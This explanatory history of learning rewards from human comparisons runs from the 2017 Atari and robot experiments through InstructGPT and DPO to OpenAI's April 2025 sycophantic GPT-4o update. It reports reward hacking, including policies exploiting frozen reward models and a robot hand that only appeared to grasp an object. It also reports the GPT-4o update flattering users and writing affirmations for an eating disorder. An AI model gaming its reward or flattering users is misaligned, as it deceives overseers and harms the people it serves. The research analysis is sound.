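Christiano and colleagues replaced the short feature lists of the earlier robot systems with deep neural networks and hired contractors to judge thousands of clips. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on the project for OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg for DeepMind.

Although the researchers were motivated by AI safety, they tested the system on simulated robots and on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. These tasks already have a score, which the researchers hid from the program and used to measure how much of the goal it had learned from the comparisons.

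The tasks were much harder than those in earlier work. The Atari programs received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers, compared with two numbers for Mountain Car. Even so, in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei described the results as limited to very simple environments.

### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes at the same time:

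1. The policy plays, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the policy's play and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers that she can't tell.
3. The reward model trains on the answers so far, which changes the rewards that the policy receives.

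The processes run in parallel, so the policy keeps training while the person decides. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons showed a policy acting at random, and the reward model trained on them before the policy began to learn. After that, the system requested comparisons less and less often. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some comparisons for the new situations that a better policy reaches.

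Each clip lasts one to two seconds, or 25 steps in the Atari games. The person compares whole clips, but training the policy requires a reward at every step. The reward model therefore assigns a reward to each step, and a clip's latent score is the sum of these rewards. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the person's choice from the difference between the two clips' scores.

If the reward model gives 0.06 to each step of clip A and 0.02 to each step of clip B, the totals over 25 steps are 1.5 and 0.5, and people should prefer A 73% of the time. A single comparison can't show which step made the difference. But if people keep preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, whatever else happens in them, training raises the reward for that moment.

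People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The Bradley–Terry model treats such slips as almost impossible when the gap is large, so one slip could distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. A random answer favours each clip half the time, so a predicted probability *P* becomes:

0.9*P* + 0.05

If the reward model assigns a 99.9% probability to the person picking A, but she picks B, the training penalty is about 3.0 instead of 6.9.

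The system puts the outputs of an ensemble of three reward models on the same scale and averages them to get the policy's reward. It also generates ten times as many candidate pairs as people will compare, then shows them the pairs on which the models disagree most.

### Keeping the goal out of the game

Even when the score is hidden, a program can pick up the goal from other cues. A simulated robot's run normally ends when it falls over. If the robot gets a positive reward at every step, it can get more by staying up, so it might learn to balance without anyone telling it to. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden score, which the program could learn about only through comparisons. In the games, they concealed lost lives and the end of each game, and blacked out the score on the screen. In the driving game Enduro, they also blacked out the speedometer.

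The contractors knew the goal because they read a short description of each task, and those who judged games first played for five minutes. For BeamRider, a shooting game, the instructions described hitting enemy ships as good and getting hit as very bad. These tests therefore show how well comparisons convey a goal the researchers could already describe, but give less evidence about goals that nobody can describe.

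### Robots, games and a backflip

The eight robot tasks included balancing a pole and making a simulated ant walk. The comparisons came either from people or from a program that looked up which clip had the higher hidden score. With 700 computed comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, even though ordinary reinforcement learning receives the score at every step. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as computed ones to equally useful, except on the ant task, where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to look first for a robot that was standing upright.

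With 1,400 computed comparisons, the system did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward makes the task easier to learn because it gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high score. A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper found this explanation unsatisfying, because the comparisons contained less information than the score (NIPS, 2017). The conference version mentions two other possible explanations, the scale of the rewards and a setting that encourages the policy to explore.

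The seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. Training on these usually worked about as well as training on the same number of computed comparisons, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer computed comparisons. With 3,300 computed comparisons, the system matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but it never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout.

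In Enduro, a program trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the real score with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. An untrained program rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it has few successes to learn from. The contractors preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, so the program could also learn from attempts that fell short.

The system failed on Qbert and Breakout. Leike and colleagues wrote that it "failed to work at all" on them, a harsher description than the paper's. In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the program trained by people never got past the first level. Computed comparisons eventually brought its performance close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the human answers were probably the problem. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be too confusing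 to judge. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the program scored 20 with computed comparisons, or 50 with enough of them.

Every result with human comparisons comes from a single run, whereas the results with computed comparisons average three runs for each game and five for each robot. This matters because deep reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs, even with the same settings. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes how Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project. When he repeated a successful run on a very simple task three times with the same settings, only one of the three worked. Luck could have contributed to both the success with the ant and the failure at Qbert.

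The researchers also taught three behaviours that had no existing score. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI, the policy trained for about 70 hours of simulated time, and a handwritten reward that took the researchers two hours produced a less elegant flip. A simulated cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

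A video can also mislead the person watching it. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

### $25 of computing and $36 of labour

The 5,500 comparisons for a game covered at most 275,000 steps of play, about half a per cent of the 50 million steps in a training run. A run took about a day and cost about $25 on a rented computer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

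Halving the number of comparisons would therefore cut the total only from $61 to $43, and they concluded that reducing labour further was already bringing diminishing returns. Leike and colleagues nevertheless thought the method would have to need fewer comparisons before it suited real-world problems. The two views are compatible because a real-world task such as cooking a meal is harder to judge than a second of Pong. Amodei suggested letting people give richer feedback, for example in words or by pointing to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

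The estimate also covers only one successful run. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, partly because he had to repeat runs. The project took him eight months instead of the three he had planned, and most of the work was debugging.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested what each part of their method contributed by removing it and training again with computed comparisons. On the robot tasks, they replaced clips with single frames, and the programs learned much less from the same number of comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People need a moment to understand any scene, so cutting a clip below a second or two saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this was true.

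Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, found a similar effect with a simulated cheetah and 300 comparisons from each simulated teacher. Programs trained on shorter clips learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, and programs trained on 50-step clips overtook them. Simulated teachers judge long clips as quickly as short ones, so the experiment doesn't show which length makes the best use of a person's time.

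In another test, the reward model learned from each clip's true total score instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though the scores contained more information and no errors. This is probably because the robots' rewards vary greatly in size, which makes the exact totals hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better.

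Comparisons can therefore be easier for a machine to learn from, whether or not people find them easier to give. Christiano and colleagues published no figures on whether people gave comparisons more consistently than scores.

Asking about the pairs on which the three reward models disagreed was sometimes worse than asking about random pairs. Rahtz had the same impression, and in the notes to his code he wondered whether the method selects too many strange clips and too few common ones. His version learned Pong from computed comparisons and the new Enduro behaviour from human ones. It had no ensemble, no allowance for random answers and no gradual reduction in questions, so the basic loop can work without them. He also noted that his Enduro comparisons covered nearly every position of the car on the track, so the reward model might have memorised examples instead of generalising from them.

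Zhou and Biyik (2026) write in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that disagreement within an ensemble is still the most common measure of uncertainty for choosing questions. They instead train one network and track its uncertainty along a few directions in which its weights can vary, which is much faster than training several networks. Their method predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives on simulated control tasks. In the tests by Adikari and colleagues, choosing uncertain pairs improved results only modestly, and less than using longer clips did.

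When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win them, so it kept the ball going back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. Leike and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, made possible by a reward model that overrated situations nobody had judged. With continuing feedback, a person could compare one of these rallies with a winning shot and prefer the shot.

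### Judging a clip by where it leads

Adding up the rewards in a clip ignores what is about to happen. A NIPS reviewer suspected that people take this into account, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested the idea in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The other shows a car that starts close to the wall and escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the summed reward favours the first.

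They propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving, a quantity they call regret. When actions have predictable results:

regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose a car loses 50 points for a crash and 1 for a scrape. The first car loses nothing during the clip, but by the end it is certain to crash. It could have finished with 0, so its regret is 50. The second car scores −1, which is the best it could do from where it started, so its regret is 0. The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will almost always choose the second.

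Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons for a driving task on a grid. Regret predicted the comparisons better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most studies still assume summed reward, which a reward model can calculate directly.

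The 2017 instructions may have reduced the problem by telling contractors to consider only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the program had got into its situation. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of influence directly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they trained people to judge by either summed reward or regret, people's answers closely followed the rule they had been taught. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects. However, trained people may find it too tiring to apply the rule to a new task.

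### What the researchers took from earlier systems

Christiano and colleagues were open about their debts. The table shows the main ones:

| Earlier work | What they kept | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) | Learning a reward from comparisons, then training a policy on it | Clips instead of whole runs, and neural networks instead of weighted sums |
| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Asking people to compare short clips | Clips that start in different situations, a learned reward instead of a target policy, and real people |
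| Daniel and colleagues (2014) | Asking where the reward model is uncertain | Disagreement between networks instead of a Gaussian process |

Comparing clips instead of whole runs saved a great deal of labour. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time.

Wilson's group started both clips from the same situation. This requires a simulator that researchers can reset to any point, and in a complicated game most random starting points are useless. Christiano and colleagues instead took clips from whatever situations the policy reached. One clip could therefore begin in a much better position than the other, which is one reason to tell contractors to ignore what happened before the clip.

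The reviewers disagreed about how much this added. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, and another called its contribution "rather incremental". The third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. Rahtz took eight months to reproduce the work even with the published method to follow, which suggests that combining the parts was difficult in practice.

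### Adding demonstrations in 2018

A policy that starts by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so people have only dull clips to compare. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by first training the policy to imitate an expert player, then improving it with up to 6,800 comparisons. In some tests, they created more comparisons automatically by pairing the expert's clips with the policy's early clips and marking the expert's as better. Inverse reinforcement learning also relies on the assumption that the expert's behavior is better, but here people's later comparisons could help the policy outperform the expert.

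They dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added three games that are hard to explore. The table shows average scores, all with automatically computed comparisons. The column for demonstrations includes these comparisons, and the program in the next column also had demonstrations.

| Game | 2017 system | 2018, comparisons only | 2018, with demonstrations | Trained on the real score | Expert |
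|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |
| Hero | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | – | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
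| Private Eye | – | – | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |

The first two columns differ mainly in the reinforcement learning algorithm, yet scores were much higher in some games and much lower in others. A single game's score therefore depends as much on the algorithm as on the comparisons. Demonstrations helped most clearly in games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone led to no progress. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

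Human comparisons worked about as well as computed ones in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People answered 5% to 10% of the comparisons wrongly. Assuming that 10% of answers are random accounts for an error rate of only 5%, since a random answer is right half the time.

Some of the trouble came from people trying to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalise dying, and the policy became passive. In Breakout and Pong, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. The same kind of help had worked well in Enduro a year earlier.

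Ibarz and colleagues also examined reward hacking. They froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new policy. This never worked significantly better than training with a reward model that was still learning, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse. The new policy exploited loopholes in the frozen model, so its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, people could mark down a loophole once the policy began to use it, and the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking.

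*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) investigated why a reward model can train one policy well but fail to train another. The researchers trained a simulated cheetah with computed comparisons and varied how long it practised between rounds of questions. More practice improved the original policy but led to worse results when new policies were trained on the frozen reward. Their explanation is that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about a beginner's clumsy behaviour.

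In a small grid world with two rooms, averaging five reward models solved the problem. Every new policy did at least as well as the original, whereas many did much worse with only one reward model. A single network sometimes gave very high rewards to places it had no data on, and averaging reduced these errors. So the 2017 ensemble may have been useful even where using it to choose questions was not, although the grid world is far simpler than an Atari game.

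McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward model hasn't really learned the goal if it can train only the policy it was trained alongside. Someone who only wants a program that plays Pong can discard the reward model after training, but a researcher who wants to train a stronger program later can't assume the old reward model will still work.

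## From game clips to language models

To apply the 2017 method to text, researchers started from a language model that could already write. A program that strings words together at random will almost never produce a sentence worth judging, whereas random button presses in Pong will sometimes score a point. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They built the reward model from the same network, because scoring text also requires understanding it.

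Work on language models also replaced clips with whole answers. The Atari reward model gave a reward at every step, whereas the language reward model gives a single score to a finished piece of text. A labeller who reads the whole answer knows how it ends, unlike one who watches a clip that stops just before a crash. However, a single score doesn't show how much each sentence contributed to it.

The other main change was the KL penalty. A program playing Atari games can press only a few buttons, but a language model can write any string of characters, including gibberish unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

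### How the penalty works

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The trained policy writes that answer with probability *π*(*y*|*x*), and the starting model writes it with probability *ρ*(*y*|*x*). The policy's reward is:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*))

The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero if they give every answer the same probability.

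Suppose a model can write only three summaries of the Mill Bridge story. A is accurate, B is vague, and C is full of unnecessary place names, which the reward model overrates. A policy that always writes C has a penalty of log(1/0.01), or 4.6, because the starting model writes C only 1% of the time. With *β* at 1, its reward after the penalty is 2.5 − 4.6 = −2.1. A policy that always writes A gets a higher reward, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

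The best policy mixes the answers. To find it, multiply each starting probability by e^(*r*/*β*), then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

| | A: accurate | B: vague | C: place names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Starting model | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Best policy, *β* = 1 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Best policy, *β* = 0.25 | 52% | under 1% | 47% |
| Best policy, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

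A strong penalty improves the summaries while preventing C from dominating. But the penalty doesn't depend on quality, so it would suppress an excellent summary just as strongly if the starting model rarely wrote it.

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a test that rewarded positive-sounding text, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The labellers judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

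### Melodies and chatbots

The penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system pursues a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. For melodies, they first trained a network on existing music to predict the next note. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning to follow rules of music theory, and penalised it for moving away from the original. They doubted that the rules captured everything that makes music good, so they used them to correct what the network had learned instead of replacing it. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than the original network's.

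Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the idea to chatbots. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and rewarded replies that asked questions or led to cheerful messages, longer conversations or typed laughter. A chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question every turn and made every reply as long as possible, with nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible, polite and cheerful replies.

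Crowd workers rated each chatbot on five seven-point scales. The totals ranged from 14.0 to 14.7 with the penalty and from 10.6 to 11.9 without it. Even so, reinforcement learning didn't raise the quality ratings above those of the starting model, probably because the rewards missed much of what makes a conversation good. Users could also vote replies up or down, but there were too few votes to train a good chatbot.

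Preference learning had reached dialogue even earlier. In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) turned people's ratings of conversations into pairs, as Microsoft had done with grades for web pages, and looked for a reward that would put the conversations in the order the ratings gave. Their method outperformed the other algorithms they tested.

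### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues combined a pretrained language model, a reward model fitted to human choices and a KL penalty. They credited the penalty to Jaques's work. Labellers read each prompt and picked the best of four outputs, which spread the effort of reading over more options. The reward model used Luce's rule to predict the choice. Because four samples from one model can be very alike, this left it open to Debreu's objection about near-identical options.

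In an earlier version of the project, labellers rated samples from 1 to 10. Their ratings drifted during training because they adjusted to the changing quality of the samples, much as Knox and Stone had suspected their trainers did.

The first tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the text of a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's for 88% of passages in the happy style and 86% in the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 choices instead made little difference.

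Summaries were harder, and the model mostly learned to copy. After training on 60,000 choices, it lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Copying the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model on both.

Copying helps keep a summary accurate. The researchers checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles, and the model's were accurate for 26 of the posts and 29 of the articles. Summaries from a model trained to imitate human ones were accurate for only 8 and 19. That model often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. This doesn't explain why the labellers preferred copied text to good human summaries.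 The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Two researchers picked the same best output about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The training system optimized its reward even when the reward was wrong. One night a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-scoring text while keeping its English natural. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by morning the model was writing only sexually explicit text.

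The researchers had collected many of the choices while the policy was training, as in the 2017 experiment. This kept the reward model up to date, but they often discovered bad labelling only after training had finished. They concluded that it would be better to collect labels in large batches and retrain between batches.

### Better labels for summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting comparisons in batches and worked much more closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which took thousands of hours of labelling.

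Their 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that labellers preferred to Reddit users' summaries of their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on preferences wrote longer summaries, which accounted for part of their advantage. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. That version also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained specifically to do so.

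Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries, so nobody knows how well training a model to imitate such summaries would have worked with the same labelling effort. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comparisons are the best use of a labeller's time.

The reward model had learned more than a preference for certain words. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the correct version 97% of the time. But the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers' improvements made a summary shorter, it preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

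### A small model preferred to a large one

Summarising is one task, but customers of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model wanted it to write stories, answer questions and brainstorm. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help turn it into InstructGPT, in three steps:

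1. Labellers wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the imitating model against the reward model, with a KL penalty, on another 31,000 prompts.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, far more data than a single choice. But the comparisons overlap, because each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted: it learned quirks of the training data that didn't carry over to new answers. They fixed this by training on all the comparisons for a prompt together.

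Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translating French. To limit the damage, they added a term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text:

objective = average *R*(*x*, *y*) + *γ* × average log *π*(ordinary text)

The number *γ* sets the weight of the second term, which greatly reduced the losses without making labellers like the answers less.

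Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

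Comparisons only partly explain the famous result, because InstructGPT had also learned from the labellers' written answers. A fairer test of their contribution is to compare the full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only to imitate those answers. Labellers preferred the full version 73% of the time, a substantial gain, although it also had more human data and training.

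Labellers whose answers were not used in training liked InstructGPT about as much as those whose answers were. But both groups were hired through the same companies, so their ratings are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

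### When the score rises and approval falls

Stiennon and colleagues also tested for over-optimisation, where training a policy too hard against its reward model makes its outputs worse. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. At first the summaries improved. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

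The same failure occurred when the researchers optimised ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than it did with the learned reward, and at a much lower level.

Mapping the decline in detail would take a huge number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

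They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the policy alone, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*)

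The numbers *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Suppose that for best-of-*n* sampling *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 0.8 when *d* is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. By the time *d* reaches 4, the gain is gone, but the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more.

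Ordinary noise can't fully explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Choosing answers that score two points higher would then raise the true quality by one point on average, so quality would improve more slowly than the score but wouldn't fall. The errors must therefore violate these assumptions, for instance by growing larger on unfamiliar kinds of text.

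The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings. Their gold model was also perfectly consistent and had the same design as the models it trained, whereas people make mistakes and may object to things that no reward model has learned to detect.

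### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF was awkward to run because it involved training several large networks and generating new text throughout. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

They started from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the starting probabilities by e^(*r*/*β*). If the reward determines the best policy, the policy must also reveal the reward. Rearranging the formula gives:

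*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)) + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the total used to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Calculating it is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But *Z*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so *Z*(*x*) cancels.

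We can check this against the earlier table. With *β* at 1, the best policy raised the probability of summary A from 60% to 79% and lowered that of B from 39% to 17%. The logarithms of those changes are about 0.28 and −0.83. Their difference is 1.1, which matches the gap between the reward model's scores of 1.5 and 0.4.

The training penalty for each comparison is therefore:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(*s*(loser) − *s*(winner)))], where *s*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*))

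This is the same loss RankNet used, except that the score comes from the language model's own probabilities. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it changes the model most when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

On Stiennon's Reddit data, GPT-4 rated summaries from direct preference optimisation (DPO) better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. People comparing the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These tests used models with up to 6 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3.

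DPO merges two of the five ingredients, generalising the scores and optimising behaviour against them. It still needs comparisons, and it still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it can't represent circular preferences either. It also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so people don't see the new policy's mistakes unless someone collects another round.

Removing the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation either. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in training and wondered whether over-optimisation was the cause. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), work published in 2024 found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model.

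### What people still compare

Human comparisons now have a narrower role than they had in InstructGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that preference training mostly shapes a model's style and improves its ability less. Developers teach models to follow instructions by training them to imitate good answers, and improve their maths by rewarding verifiably correct answers. Checking whether an answer is right doesn't depend on a learned score, so it avoids one cause of over-optimisation.

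Even where preferences still matter, people don't have to supply every one. By 2022, researchers were having language models label pairs of answers for qualities such as harmlessness, while people supplied only a written rubric. Lambert's book also covers rubrics tailored to individual prompts. Companies keep much of this research private, so it is hard to establish the exact mixture of human and AI judgments behind the leading models. But Lambert describes a large industry that sells RLHF training and related services, so developers evidently still pay for them.

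AI judges that replace human labellers still depend partly on people. The models that Rafailov and colleagues describe as labelling answers had themselves learned from human feedback. Someone also has to check the AI's judgments, which can change with the wording of the question. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary covered the important points better, it preferred DPO's summaries to standard RLHF's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54%. They chose the second wording because its results were closer to those of their human judges.

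## ChatGPT and the thumbs-up signal, April 2025

Companies pay labellers to rate a chatbot's answers, but users will rate some for free. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

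### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That week OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

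OpenAI wrote that, besides complimenting people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Adding a reward reduces the influence of the others. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on thumbs ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.64. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.6, even though the scores from each reward are the same. OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.

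In its second account, OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked good alone but that they might have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the obvious test. OpenAI sounded more certain in the first account, where it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

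### The checks that missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

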